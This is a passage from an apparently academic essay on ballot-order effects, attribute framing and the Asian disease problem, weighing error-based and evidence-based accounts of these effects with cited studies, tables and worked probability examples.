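Even this comparison can mislead, because a single draw settles the order in every district. One study of the 2000 presidential election found that George W. Bush did about 9.5 percentage points better in the Californian districts where he was listed first than in those where he was listed last. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, pointed out that the districts where he was listed first happened to have more registered Republicans. When they compared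 first position with all the other positions, his advantage fell to about one point, which could easily have been chance.

Ho and Imai addressed this problem by pooling many draws. They analysed 473 candidates in 80 statewide races between 1978 and 2002 and found that the advantage of being listed first depended heavily on the type of race. They found no advantage for Democrats and Republicans in general elections, but all candidates gained in primaries, where a party's voters choose its nominee and can't use party labels to tell the candidates apart.

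| Average gain from first place, in percentage points | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| Republicans | −0.06 | 2.2 |
| Libertarians | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| Candidates for nonpartisan office | 2.0 | 3.4 |

A gain of 0.2 percentage points matters to a party that gets 1 or 2% of the vote. Ho and Imai estimated that a different ballot order might have changed the winner in 7 of 59 primaries.

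Other researchers dispute the zeros in the table. In *Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect*, Pasek, Schneider and colleagues (2014) studied 402 candidates in 76 Californian general election races and found a small advantage throughout. More than 93% of the candidates did better when listed first, according to MacInnis, Miller and colleagues (2021) in *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire*, who add that Ho and Imai's data contained many entry errors. They also found gains of 1.7 points for Donald Trump and 1.5 for Hillary Clinton in New Hampshire's 2016 presidential vote. Ho and Imai's margin of error for the major parties is about a point either way, so their figures are still compatible with a small effect, though not with anything like 9.5 points.

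The evidence for obscure local offices is much firmer, because there are so many elections for them. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) analyzes more than 29,000 local elections in California and finds that being listed first raised a candidate's vote share by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points and their chance of winning by about 5 points. *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government* (Firoozi and Carney, 2025), which uses much of the same data, finds an average gain in vote share of 1.5 points, ranging from roughly zero for mayors to as much as 4 points for school superintendents and public finance officers.

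### Doris's argument and Levy's reply

The philosopher John Doris uses ballot order as a leading example in his argument that people are often not in charge of what they do. He thinks an action is truly someone's own when it expresses her values, and that it doesn't express them if she would not accept its cause as a reason once she knew about it. A voter who learned that she chose Smith over Jones because Smith's name came first would presumably be embarrassed, and would not reply that coming first is a point in Smith's favour. If such causes are common, Doris argues, people act on their own reasons much less often than they think.

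Levy answers that coming first may be a point in Smith's favour, because lists usually put the best first. A voter who has learned this from thousands of lists, and who knows nothing about Smith or Jones, can reasonably treat the order as a recommendation. Levy adds that the voter's embarrassment proves little, because people can respond to a good reason without being able to recognise it as one.

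Doris and Levy are partly talking about different things. Doris is right that the order of names on a Californian ballot is worthless as a guide to the candidates. Levy's claim is about the habit the voter brings to the ballot, and a habit can track good reasons most of the time and still go wrong in a particular case. The tourist with the altered map also follows a habit that is usually reliable. Levy thinks he is beyond criticism, but that is only because he doesn't know about the pranksters. A voter who knows that officials shuffled the names and still follows the order is more like a tourist who has heard about the pranksters and keeps following the map.

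In some elections, the order of candidates carries information about them. In much of Europe, parties rank their candidates, and voters can pick individuals from the party's list. *The first one wins*, a study of the 2014 Belgian election, found that candidates higher on the list had more political experience. Voters use this order as evidence. In an experiment reported in *Does high on the ballot means highly competent?* (Devroe and Wauters, 2020), participants judged the candidate at the head of a list to be more competent than one in the middle, even when the candidates were otherwise alike.

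Judicial elections in North Carolina provide a striking example of voters using order as information. In *Ballot Design and Electoral Outcomes*, Arlotto, Belloni and colleagues (2025) studied a ballot on which the order of the parties differed between races. They estimated that this difference led 12% of Democratic partisans and 15% of Republican partisans to vote for the wrong candidate. They found no such effect in judicial races where the ballot showed each candidate's party. Apparently many voters assumed that their party's candidate would be in the same place as in the other races. That guess was reasonable, though wrong, and it changed far more votes than a random order usually does.

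### Who would be recommending the first name?

Levy says that ballot order matters only to people who find the choice difficult, and he cites Pasek and colleagues, whose results point that way. The advantage of being listed first was larger for less visible offices, in races that weren't close, and in years with higher turnout, when more casual voters take part. In *Are Ballot Order Effects Heterogeneous?*, King and Leigh found a bigger effect in parts of Australia where voters were younger and less fluent in English. These comparisons are between races or places, so they are only indirect evidence about individual voters' knowledge. But *Moderators of Candidate Name-Order Effects in Elections* describes an online experiment in which participants chose between two invented candidates, and the effect was again strongest among those who had less information.

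This fits the second of the evidence account's three predictions, but it does little to separate the accounts, because carelessness produces the same pattern. In *Who Misvotes?*, Shue and Luttmer studied California's 2003 recall election, which had 135 candidates, and found that minor candidates got almost twice their usual share of the vote when their names were next to a major candidate's. Nobody takes a place beside a famous name as a recommendation, so the extra votes evidently came from people who marked the wrong line. These mistakes were most common in precincts with many voters who were young, poor, less educated or didn't speak English.

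The prediction about random cues is more useful. California holds its alphabet draw in public and notifies the press beforehand. During the recall campaign, the Los Angeles Times' *When it comes to voting, we're creatures of habit* reported that the law required officials to shuffle the names. Voters could therefore know that the order meant nothing. But few studies have measured how many do, and people who can't name a single candidate for school superintendent have probably not read about the draw either. A small minority could also produce the effect, since a gain of 1.5 points requires only three voters in every 200 to follow the order.

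Even a small chance that candidates are listed by merit can give an uninformed voter a reason to choose the first. Suppose a voter knows nothing about any of five candidates, and thinks there is a 10% chance that they are listed by merit and a 90% chance that the order is random. The first candidate then has a 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28% chance of being the best, against 18% for each of the others, so with no other information she should pick the first.

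It is hard to say, though, who a voter thinks chose the order of the names. A company can recommend a pension fund, but election officials are supposed to be neutral, and most voters would be outraged to learn that officials had ranked the candidates. Some American states give the top place to incumbents or to the party that won the last election, so a voter might assume that the first candidate is the incumbent. California ballots already list each candidate's occupation and mark incumbents, so a voter there would learn nothing more from the order.

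Levy's own advice, to defer to people who know more, is also a reason not to choose the first name. An American voter who knows nothing about a race can easily defer by leaving it blank and letting better-informed voters decide. MacInnis and colleagues suggest that many vote anyway because they feel that a good citizen should.

### Advice, the first acceptable name, or carelessness

A voter may pick the first name without treating its position as evidence. She may read down the list and stop as soon as she finds somebody good enough, a strategy that the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Ho and Imai explain their results this way. In their model, reading about each further candidate takes effort, and a voter stops when the effort outweighs the expected benefit, which is tiny because one vote almost never decides an election. Position gives voters no information about the candidates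 in this model, which correctly predicts larger effects on longer lists and in races without party labels.

If the chance that a voter finds the candidate in place *r* acceptable is *p<sub>r</sub>*, the chance that she votes for that candidate is

*p<sub>r</sub>* × (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − *p*<sub>r−1</sub>)

because she must first have rejected everybody higher up. With three candidates, each acceptable to half the voters, the first gets 50% of the vote, the second 25% and the third 12.5%, and the rest of the voters find nobody they like. Under this model it matters a great deal who is above a candidate and not at all who is below.

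The third possibility is that voters don't consider the candidates at all. In Australia, voting is compulsory and voters for the lower house must number every candidate. A "donkey vote" is a ballot numbered from top to bottom, which some people cast out of indifference and others as a protest. A donkey vote alone doesn't show whether the voter ignored the candidates, since anybody who took the list for a ranking would fill it in the same way. But *Analyzing ballot order effects when voters rank candidates*, which covers American elections of 2022, found that some voters mark geometric patterns on a grid-style ballot even when each voter gets a random order. Those patterns are hard to see as deference to anyone.

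The three explanations make different predictions:

| Why voters pick the first name | Effect of learning that the order is random | Who gains if a weaker rival replaces a stronger one |
|---|---|---|
| They take the order as a recommendation | The advantage should vanish | Candidates above and below the rival |
| They stop at the first acceptable name | None | Only candidates below the rival |
| They vote carelessly | None | Nobody |

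Parties in Bavaria rank their candidates on regional lists, but a candidate who is also standing for a local seat comes off the list in that district, and everyone below her moves up one place. Däubler and Rudolph used this in *Cue-Taking, Satisficing, or Both?* (2018) to compare the same candidates at different positions across districts. Moving from second place to first more than quadrupled a candidate's share of the party's vote. Candidates also did better when those above them were less appealing, but the appeal of those below made no consistent difference. Däubler and Rudolph concluded that voters read down the list and stop at someone good enough, and that a high position itself helps a candidate seem good enough.

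In Bavaria, voters can sensibly treat a high place on the ballot as a recommendation, because the party has recommended the people at the top. Where a lottery sets the order, the advantage of being listed first should come only from voters who read down the list and stop at a candidate they find acceptable. Several Californian results fit this. Firoozi and Carney found that first place gave incumbents about three times the advantage it gave other candidates. In city council and education races without an incumbent, the advantage was two to four times as large for candidates whose job titles suggested relevant experience. Voters who stop at the first qualified candidate would produce this pattern, but so might voters who treat the order as a recommendation, since a small push changes more votes for a candidate already in contention than for one hardly anyone would choose.

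Satisficing doesn't fully explain the effect of ballot order either. Meredith and Salant (2012) found that it left some results unexplained in Californian elections for city councils and school boards, where voters choose several winners. Firoozi and Carney found that being listed last also helped candidates in races with five or more, about half as much as being listed first. *Order Effects of Ballot Position without Information-Induced Confirmatory Bias* (Johnson and Miles, 2011) describes a mock election in which people knew nothing about the candidates, and those at both ends of the list did well. A voter who expects the best name first has no reason to favour the last, so it is likelier that names at either end of a list stand out.

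So the first candidate's advantage on randomly ordered ballots probably owes little to voters treating the order as a recommendation, but that doesn't make the voters irrational. Someone who has no idea which candidate is better loses nothing by choosing the first name. Someone who stops at the first good candidate saves effort on a choice that her vote will almost certainly not decide. That defence appeals to resource rationality rather than evidence. The clearest failure is to prefer one candidate and mark another by mistake.

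A direct test would be inexpensive. PoliSciData's *Unpacking Ballot Order Effects* proposes randomising the order of names for everyone and telling half the voters, in a note on the ballot, that the order is random and implies no endorsement. If the first candidate's advantage shrank among those who read the note, the difference would measure how much of the advantage came from voters taking the order as advice. Ho and Imai suspected that a cue might still influence voters who knew it was random, citing Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment.

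## The same fact in positive or negative words

Someone describing a fact can usually choose between different ways of putting it. A doctor can tell a patient that 85% of people who have a treatment survive for at least five years, or that 15% die within five years. A shop can sell the same ground beef as 85% lean or as 15% fat. The two statements in each pair are equivalent, but people think better of the treatment and the beef when they hear the positive version.

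Psychologists call this attribute framing, because the wording describes a single attribute of a single thing. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth used the name in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (1998) to distinguish it from experiments in which people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. In the best-known demonstration, from 1988, Levin and Gaeth had consumers rate ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat", and those who saw the lean label gave better ratings. The gap was smaller among people who also tasted the meat. That fits the evidence account, since tasting provides first-order evidence, though anyone would expect a label to matter less once people have eaten the beef.

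The effect is usually moderate. Leong (2020), in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*, asked 439 students to imagine recruiting for a basketball team and to rate a player who had either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. Students who read "made" rated him higher, by a little under half a standard deviation. A randomly chosen student from that group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference. For beef described as 85% lean or 15% fat, the gap was about 0.4 standard deviations in one of Leong's experiments and 0.3 in another. When McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, had the same people rate the beef under both descriptions, one after the other, 45% gave two different ratings and the rest gave the same rating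 twice.

Positive wording isn't always more effective. Donovan and Jalleh (1999), in *Positively versus Negatively Framed Product Attributes*, noted that studies of health messages had given mixed results that tended to favour negative wording. But health messages often urge people to do something, and the negative version warns them what may happen if they don't.

### What a listener can learn from the wording

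On the error account, description invariance requires the same response to both statements because they are logically equivalent. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, replied that the same response is required only if the statements are also equivalent in information, meaning that a listener can learn nothing relevant to her choice from the speaker's use of one rather than the other. They call it information leakage when a speaker's choice between logically equivalent wordings reveals something about the speaker's knowledge or attitude.

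The two kinds of equivalence are different. In a later chapter, *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie accept that if A and B are logically equivalent, whatever follows from A also follows from B, so knowing A can't be more useful than knowing B. But they point out that a participant knows A only because somebody said A, and "somebody said A" is not equivalent to "somebody said B".

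For a wording to be informative, speakers need only use it more often in some circumstances than in others. Suppose they are likelier to say "A" when some condition C holds than when it doesn't:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

If the only alternative is "B", it follows from Bayes' rule that

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

so a listener who doesn't know whether C holds should be more confident of it after hearing "A" than after hearing "B".

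In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants rolled a six-sided die six times and then described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and would expect about one black result. Others had a die with five black sides and one white one, and would expect about five. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice to make surprising results common. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of those whose die had one black side described the result by the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they would have expected.

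If a listener starts out thinking the two kinds of die equally likely and then hears "black came up three times out of six", the odds for her that the die had only one black side are 83 to 36, a probability of about 70%. Had she heard "white came up three times out of six", the odds would be 17 to 64, or about 21%. So the speaker's choice of "black" is about as strong evidence for her as a recommendation from an adviser who is right 70% of the time.

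The die experiment concerns how wording can reveal what the speaker is comparing with, which Sher and McKenzie call the reference point. A doctor who says that 15% of patients die may have in mind another treatment that kills fewer. Wording can also reveal what the speaker thinks of the thing described. People who admire something tend to mention its good side, so the description works as an implicit recommendation. Sher and McKenzie suspect that both happen because people describe things by whatever stands out to them, and being unusually common is only one way to stand out.

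### Speakers, glasses and research teams

Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson began this line of research with *What a speaker's choice of frame reveals* (2003), in which they asked people to describe a four-ounce cup that held two ounces of water. When the cup had started empty, 88% described it as half full, and when it had started full, 69% described it as half empty.

They also tested listeners. Participants read that Mary left her kitchen and came back to find that the contents of a glass had changed, and then read how she described it. They had to say whether the glass had been full or empty before. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, sets out the results:

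| What is in the glass now | Said it had been full, after Mary used "full" | Said it had been full, after Mary used "empty" |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 35% | 94% |
| One half | 50% | 80% |
| Three quarters | 56% | 79% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, but it went the same way as the others. Listeners evidently learned more from "empty" than from "full". Fisher's explanation is that "empty" is the less usual word, so it is more noticeable when somebody picks it.

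Another explanation is that people drink from glasses, so a glass on a kitchen table is more likely to have started full than empty. Suppose a listener is 70% confident at first that it was full, and speakers choose their words as they did in the cup experiment. Her confidence should fall to about 45% if she hears "half full" and rise to about 93% if she hears "half empty". The listeners' answers were lopsided in the same way, though the comparison is rough because a share of participants differs from one person's confidence.

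A critic could object that these participants were solving a puzzle about Mary's words, unlike somebody reading a meat label. Sher and McKenzie avoided this problem by giving people a full glass and an empty one and asking them, supposedly as a warm-up, to pour half the water into the empty glass and then put "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Either glass could satisfy either request, but people asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full. Afterwards, participants had no idea what the experiment was about, so listeners can pick up a reference point without trying to.

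Sher and McKenzie tested whether a speaker's attitude affects which description they choose. Duchon and colleagues (1989) had found that people playing research managers gave a larger budget to a team with 30 successful projects out of 50 than to one with 20 unsuccessful projects out of 50. Sher and McKenzie asked participants to describe a team instead of funding it. Some read that the team was admired, ambitious and responsible for revolutionary work, and others that it was hopelessly incompetent, but the success rate was the same for both. Participants were much more likely to describe the team by its successes if they had read the favourable account, so a manager who hears about successes has some reason to think well of the team.

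These experiments give good support to the evidence account's first prediction, that the cue is normally informative. They are weaker evidence of how informative it is in ordinary life, because the two research teams were very different and the speakers had no motive to deceive. A shop that wants to sell beef will call it lean however fatty it is, so its label should give a customer very little information about how the beef compares with other beef. A "15% fat" label would be more informative.

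### Passing one group's guesses to another

Even if listeners draw sensible conclusions from a wording, their ratings may shift for other reasons. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, using a design that separates the conclusions people draw from the effect of those conclusions on their ratings.

One group of participants, the modelers, read a description of a basketball player that gave either the shots he made or the shots he missed, and estimated how the typical player does. Those who read about shots made gave lower estimates of the typical player's success. The experimenters then gave each modeler's estimate, as background information, to a paired participant in a second group, the recipients. All the recipients read the same description of the player, which gave both shots made and shots missed, and then rated him.

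Suppose the player makes 40% of his shots. A reader who treats the wording as evidence might guess from "made 40%" that the average player makes 35%, while another might guess from "missed 60%" that the average is 45%. The first reader ought to think better of the player, because he seems above average to the first and below average to the second.

Leong and colleagues found that recipients rated the player more highly if the estimates they received came from modelers who had read the positive wording. The recipients showed a framing effect even though they had not seen either wording themselves.

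Psychologists call this a yoked design, because each recipient's information depends on one particular modeler. It tests what McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, call dynamic coherence. Description invariance is a static test, which requires people to give the same answer under both wordings. Dynamic coherence allows the answers to differ if the wording changes people's beliefs, but requires their preferences to change as those new beliefs alone would change them. Someone who came to think that the player was below average and then rated him more highly would violate dynamic coherence.

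Sher and McKenzie had already used the design on a puzzle about hiring. One applicant for a programming job has better grades but has written only 10 programs in the relevant language, and the other has written 70. People who see both offer the second a higher salary, but people who see only one applicant offer more if it is the first. These choices can be consistent, because the two groups have different ideas of what is normal. Most people do not know how many programs an applicant for such a job has usually written, so they guess from the applicants they have seen. When Sher and McKenzie gave those guesses to recipients, the salaries the recipients offered reversed in the same way.

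The yoked design shows that inferences are enough to produce a framing effect, but it is less clear whether they produce all of the effect in an ordinary experiment. Recipients got an explicit average, which is easier to use than a vague impression that a player is doing well, and the modelers might never have thought about the average player if nobody had asked them. The modelers may also have liked the player before they inferred anything about the average. If "made 40%" simply sounds good, a modeler may conclude that the player is good, and therefore that the average player is worse.

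Rational inference from word choice could produce an effect this large. In the die experiment, a rational listener's confidence differed by nearly 50 points depending on the word she heard. If basketball recruiters chose their words even half as consistently, a difference of half a standard deviation in ratings would be unsurprising among people who don't know what a good shooting percentage is.

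### Positive words and positive associations

The older explanation, which Levin proposed, does not depend on people inferring anything from a speaker's choice of words. Words like "lean" and "survive" have pleasant associations, "fat" and "die" have unpleasant ones, and these associations affect how people judge the thing described. If this fully explains the effect, the error account is right about attribute framing, because a word's pleasant associations are not evidence of the beef's quality.

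Fisher prefers information leakage because it also explains the effects of neutral words, such as "black" when it describes the sides of dice. Listeners are also more likely to infer that a project is behind schedule when they hear how much time has gone than when they hear how much is left. Associations with good and bad words can't explain these effects. But this argument shows only that information leakage exists, not that such associations have no effect. "Die" isn't a neutral word, and a patient might both infer something from it and recoil from it.

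A recent study of a different kind of frame gives better evidence that inference matters. In one experiment from *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 597 American adults read about research showing that girls and boys do equally well at maths. In one version girls did "just as well as" boys, and in the other boys did just as well as girls. The group that comes second in such a sentence sounds like the standard, and readers were more likely to say that boys were naturally better when boys came second. People who chose whichever group came second also did better on a separate test of picking up implied meanings (80% of answers correct, against 70% for the rest). If framing were only a failure to think about what a sentence means, we would expect people who are better at picking up implied meanings to be less affected.

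Other results favour associations, or at least a mixture. People who are bad with numbers are more susceptible to attribute framing, and *Outcome proportions, numeracy, and attribute‐framing bias* (2020) proposes that this is because they pay less attention to the figure and lean more on the positive or negative word. An advocate of the evidence account could reply that someone who can't tell whether 85% is a good survival rate has less first-order evidence and therefore more reason to listen for the speaker's opinion. *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing* (2018) reports experimental evidence that associations and attention work together. So a positive description may well lead people to notice more of something's good side, and some of that would happen whatever they thought of the speaker.

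### Basketball fans and radiologists

If people rely on the wording because they don't know what is typical, those who do know should rely on it less. In their second experiment, Leong and colleagues compared people who knew a lot about basketball with people who knew little. Those who knew a lot showed a smaller framing effect when judging a player, but not when judging a medical treatment. General intelligence or carefulness can't explain this, because either would have reduced the effect for the treatment too. The result fits the evidence account's second prediction, but the error account also predicts it.

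The physicians in the lung cancer study by McNeil and colleagues (1982) seem to contradict it. They were radiologists, who presumably knew a good deal about both treatments, yet 50% of those shown death rates preferred radiation, compared with 16% of those shown survival rates.

Leong and colleagues' participants, however, judged one treatment or one player at a time, and the wording suggested how it compared with the unknown average. McNeil's physicians chose between two treatments and saw figures for both in the same wording. Describing both surgery and radiation in terms of deaths gives no hint about which is better. McKenzie and colleagues raise this objection to using information leakage to explain choices between gambles, because the wording could explain a shift from one option to the other only if it revealed something that favoured one of them.

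The physicians' answers are weak evidence that experts draw conclusions from a speaker's words, and much stronger evidence that wording can change choices without conveying any extra information. More likely, the physicians chose differently because the same gap looked different in the two versions. Ten deaths during surgery against none during radiation is alarming, while 90 survivors against 100 sounds like a modest difference. The physicians had the complete figures, so they had little reason to defer to the questionnaire, even if counting deaths suggested that its author thought the early deaths mattered most. For this study, the error account seems to me the better one.

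### When people know that the wording is random

Experiments on attribute framing assign the wording at random, so the wording carries no information in the laboratory. McKenzie and colleagues accept this but argue that participants don't know it. A participant sees one description and responds as she would if a person had chosen it. Like the tourist with the altered map, she can reason well from misleading evidence.

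If that is the right defence, telling people that the wording is random should make the effect disappear. Leong's experiment with the 439 students tested this. Half read that a fellow recruiter had chosen whether to describe each player by shots made or shots missed, and half read that a computer had chosen at random. The students rated the player more highly after "made" in both conditions, and the random choice did not significantly shrink the effect. An experiment of this size could have missed a modest reduction, but the effect clearly persisted, contrary to the evidence account.

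Leong then tried a subtler version with beef, in which a friend picks up a packet with a torn label and describes the contents. In some cases the tear has removed one of the two descriptions, and the friend reads out the one that is left. Her wording should then be weak evidence, because she didn't choose it. The 436 participants judged the beef fattier after "15% fat" than after "85% lean", and the tear made no clear difference.

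In the next experiment, with 381 participants, some read about a friend who saw beef labelled only "85% lean" but called it "15% fat". Using a description that wasn't on the label ought to be a stronger signal than reading the label out, but it did not shift participants' ratings of how healthy the beef was any more.

These results can't by themselves decide between inference and association. A word with unpleasant associations would have the same effect whoever chose it, and so would an inference that people make automatically. The torn-label experiment does offer a hint, because it asked how lean or fatty the beef was compared with other beef on the market. That is the very thing people are supposed to infer from the wording, and they went on inferring it when they had little reason to. (The question itself used the words "lean" and "fat", so associations may have crept in there too.)

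Leong suspects that people make the inference quickly and without noticing, and can't combine it with what they have learned about how somebody chose the words. Sher and McKenzie had anticipated this with an analogy. Even if Bob knows that a nervous disorder turns up the corners of Sue's mouth, she may still look happy to him.

The analogy is good, but it weakens part of the evidence account. Bob's impression of Sue comes from a habit that works well with nearly everyone else, so he isn't stupid to have it. But if he acts as though she were happy, he is making a mistake, because he knows better. Leong's students likewise gave a computer's choice of words the same weight as a recruiter's. That looks more like a habit that is reliable in conversation, which is the weaker kind of rationality that Levy thought insufficient.

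But people can stop responding to wording in some circumstances. In Leong's last experiment, 73 pairs of students played a game with two cups. The speaker saw both cups and described one of them, the target, using either "full" or "empty". The listener saw only that message and guessed whether the target was fuller or emptier than the other cup. For the first 16 rounds, both players scored when the listener guessed correctly. For the next 16, the speaker scored only when the listener was wrong.

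| | Shared interests | Opposed interests |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker used "full" when the target was the fuller cup | 76% | 58% |
| Speaker used "full" when the target was the emptier cup | 27% | 60% |
| Listener guessed "fuller" after "full" | 76% | 51% |
| Listener guessed "fuller" after "empty" | 33% | 50% |
| Listener guessed correctly | 78% | 54% |

Once speakers' and listeners' interests diverged, speakers stopped revealing information through their choice of word, and listeners stopped paying attention to it. This matches the third prediction of the evidence account and resembles what Altmann, Falk and Grunewald found with defaults.

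Even so, the game is very different from reading a meat label. Some of the listeners' success may have come from matching "full" with "fuller". When Leong repeated the friendly version with 49 new pairs and asked whether the hidden cup was fuller or emptier than the target, pairs were as likely to settle on the reverse code as on the natural one. Listeners were also guessing a fact rather than saying how much they liked something, and they learned after every round whether they were right. A patient hears the figures for her treatment from a doctor once, and seldom learns what the doctor was comparing them with.

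## The disease problem: 200 saved or 400 dead

In the most famous framing experiment, as in the lung cancer study, people choose between two options described in the same terms.

Tversky and Kahneman published the experiment in 1981, and psychologists usually call it the Asian disease problem. Participants imagine that the United States is preparing for an unusual disease that threatens to kill 600 people. They choose between two programmes for fighting it, and the instructions tell them to treat the scientific estimates as exact. Each participant reads one row of this table:

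| | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| "Saved" version | 200 people will be saved | One chance in three that all 600 are saved, two in three that nobody is |
| "Die" version | 400 people will die | One chance in three that nobody dies, two in three that all 600 do |

Saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, so the certain option has the same outcome in both versions. The gamble is also the same in both, and on average it saves 200 people too. The certain option was chosen by 72% of people who read the "saved" version and 22% of those who read the "die" version.

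Neither choice is a mistake in itself. One person may want to be sure of saving 200 people, and another may want a chance of saving everybody. On the error account, a person makes a mistake only if her choice would depend on which version she read.

### How well the result has held up

The effect replicated, but it was smaller. In 2014, 36 teams in the Many Labs project reran the disease problem. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) reports that their combined estimate was between 53% and 67% of the original size, which makes the gap between the two framings about 30 percentage points instead of 50.

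Other estimates are close to this. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, cites a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries that found an effect almost exactly the size of the Many Labs one. He also cites a combined analysis of more than 40 studies, in which 63% of people chose the certain option when the wording was positive and 41% when it was negative. Another project varied what was at stake (human lives, animals, crops or money), the amount, the probabilities and the order of the options. The gap averaged 26 points and appeared in almost all the variations.

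Gaines's own experiment is an exception. In the autumn of 2020 he asked 1,000 Americans to imagine setting pandemic policy for their state. Ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week, and two ways of loosening them corresponded to the certain option and the gamble. Gaines thought living through a real epidemic would make the choice more familiar and perhaps more careful. The gap between the two versions was only about five points, which could easily be chance.

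Gaines's other findings don't support reading this as a sign that the effect fades when people take the decision seriously. Among the 134 respondents who knew somebody who had died of COVID, 66% chose the certain option in the "saved" version and 46% in the "die" version, though the group is too small to settle much. Most of the 11 other estimates he collected from 2020 were at least as large as the Many Labs result. His wording may have played a part, since the phrase "200 of those 600 people" makes it easier to notice the other 400. But he points out that the "die" version had no such change, and that its answers differed most from the original ones.

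### Gains, losses and the starting point

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. On this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which wording can change. "Saved" suggests a reference point at which all 600 people are dead, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests one at which everybody is alive, so every death is a loss.

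The theory adds that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before it. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman gave the value *v* of an outcome *x* as

*v*(*x*) = *x*<sup>0.88</sup> for gains, and *v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)<sup>0.88</sup> for losses

If we apply this formula to lives, multiply each value by its probability and give an outcome of zero no value, the disease problem looks like this:

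| | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| "Saved" version | *v*(200) = 106 | ⅓ × *v*(600) = 93 |
| "Die" version | *v*(−400) = −439 | ⅔ × *v*(−600) = −418 |

The certain option comes out ahead in the first row and the gamble in the second, as in the experiment. Writers often credit this to loss aversion, which the factor of 2.25 represents, but that factor multiplies both entries in the second row and so can't change their order. The pattern comes from the exponent. Because 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, a two-thirds chance of 600 feels better than 400 for certain. (Prospect theory also says that people misjudge the weight of probabilities, which can push choices the same way.)

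Prospect theory describes people's choices without defending them. Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, separates two stages at which people depart from the classical ideal. They first represent the outcomes as gains or losses, and then take more risks with losses than with gains. Someone who really had lost money might also gamble to win it back, but in a framing effect the outcomes are the same and only the wording makes them look like gains or losses.

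Animals seem to have reference points too. In an experiment that Kühberger describes, Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven. The birds then chose between a key that always gave four pellets and a key that gave two or six with equal probability. Like the people in the disease problem, they took more risks when these amounts were smaller than they expected. Birds don't read recommendations into an experimenter's words, so some of this pattern must have another cause. But the starlings had experienced getting more or less food, whereas participants in the disease problem had only the wording.

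### The half that the certain option leaves out

Kühberger noticed in 1995 that the disease problem states what the gamble could mean for all 600 people, but what the certain option means for only some of them. "200 people will be saved" leaves the reader to infer that the other 400 will die, and "400 people will die" leaves the reader to infer that the other 200 will live. When he added the missing information, the framing effect disappeared.

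His explanation is that people respond to the information they are given. If they read only about the people saved, the certain option looks purely good, and if they read only about the deaths, it looks purely bad. A complete description gives it both good and bad outcomes, as the gamble already has. Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory gives a similar explanation. It holds that people reduce the figures to a gist, so the "saved" version becomes a choice between "some people will be saved" and "some people will be saved or nobody will", which makes the certain option look better. The "die" version becomes a choice between "some people will die" and "some people will die or nobody will", which makes the certain option look worse.

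An experimenter can exploit this by choosing which halves to mention. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, combined 18 descriptions into 81 comparisons, and the framing effect ranged from very large to reversed. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, who each made four choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows how often they chose the gamble.

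| What the descriptions mention | "Saved" version | "Die" version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard problem: half of the certain option, all of the gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| All of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| "Saved" version: good half of the certain option, bad half of the gamble. "Die" version: the reverse | 11.3% | 82.3% |
| "Saved" version: bad half of the certain option, good half of the gamble. "Die" version: the reverse | 62.0% | 20.7% |

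In the third row, the "saved" version offers a choice between "200 people will be saved" and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be, while the "die" version offers a choice between 400 deaths and a one-third chance that nobody will die. The gap grows to 71 points, and in the last row it changes direction. Prospect theory alone can't predict these changes, because it doesn't specify how people interpret a phrase like "400 people will not be saved" or an incomplete description.

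Completing both descriptions cut the gap from about 24 points to 10, so the missing information probably accounts for more than half of the effect, but not all of it. Most of the earlier studies that found no effect with complete descriptions had fewer than 100 participants on that comparison, too few to rule out a gap of 10 points.

DeKay suggests that the rest arises because a negated outcome feels weaker than a plain one. "400 people will not be saved" doesn't sound as bad as "nobody will be saved", so a complete description of the certain option still sounds slightly positive in the "saved" version. In the "die" version it sounds slightly negative, because "200 people will not die" is weak comfort. He estimated that this slant is about 0.39 times as strong as that of a one-sided description, which is close to the ratio between the two gaps. This explanation doesn't justify the participants'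 choices, though, because 400 people die under the certain option in both versions.

Kühberger concludes that framing research doesn't show people to be irrational, but his explanation of the disease problem only partly excuses them. A reader can subtract 200 from 600 to find how many people the text leaves out, so overlooking them is a mistake, though an understandable one, unless she has some reason to think their fate is open.

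### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

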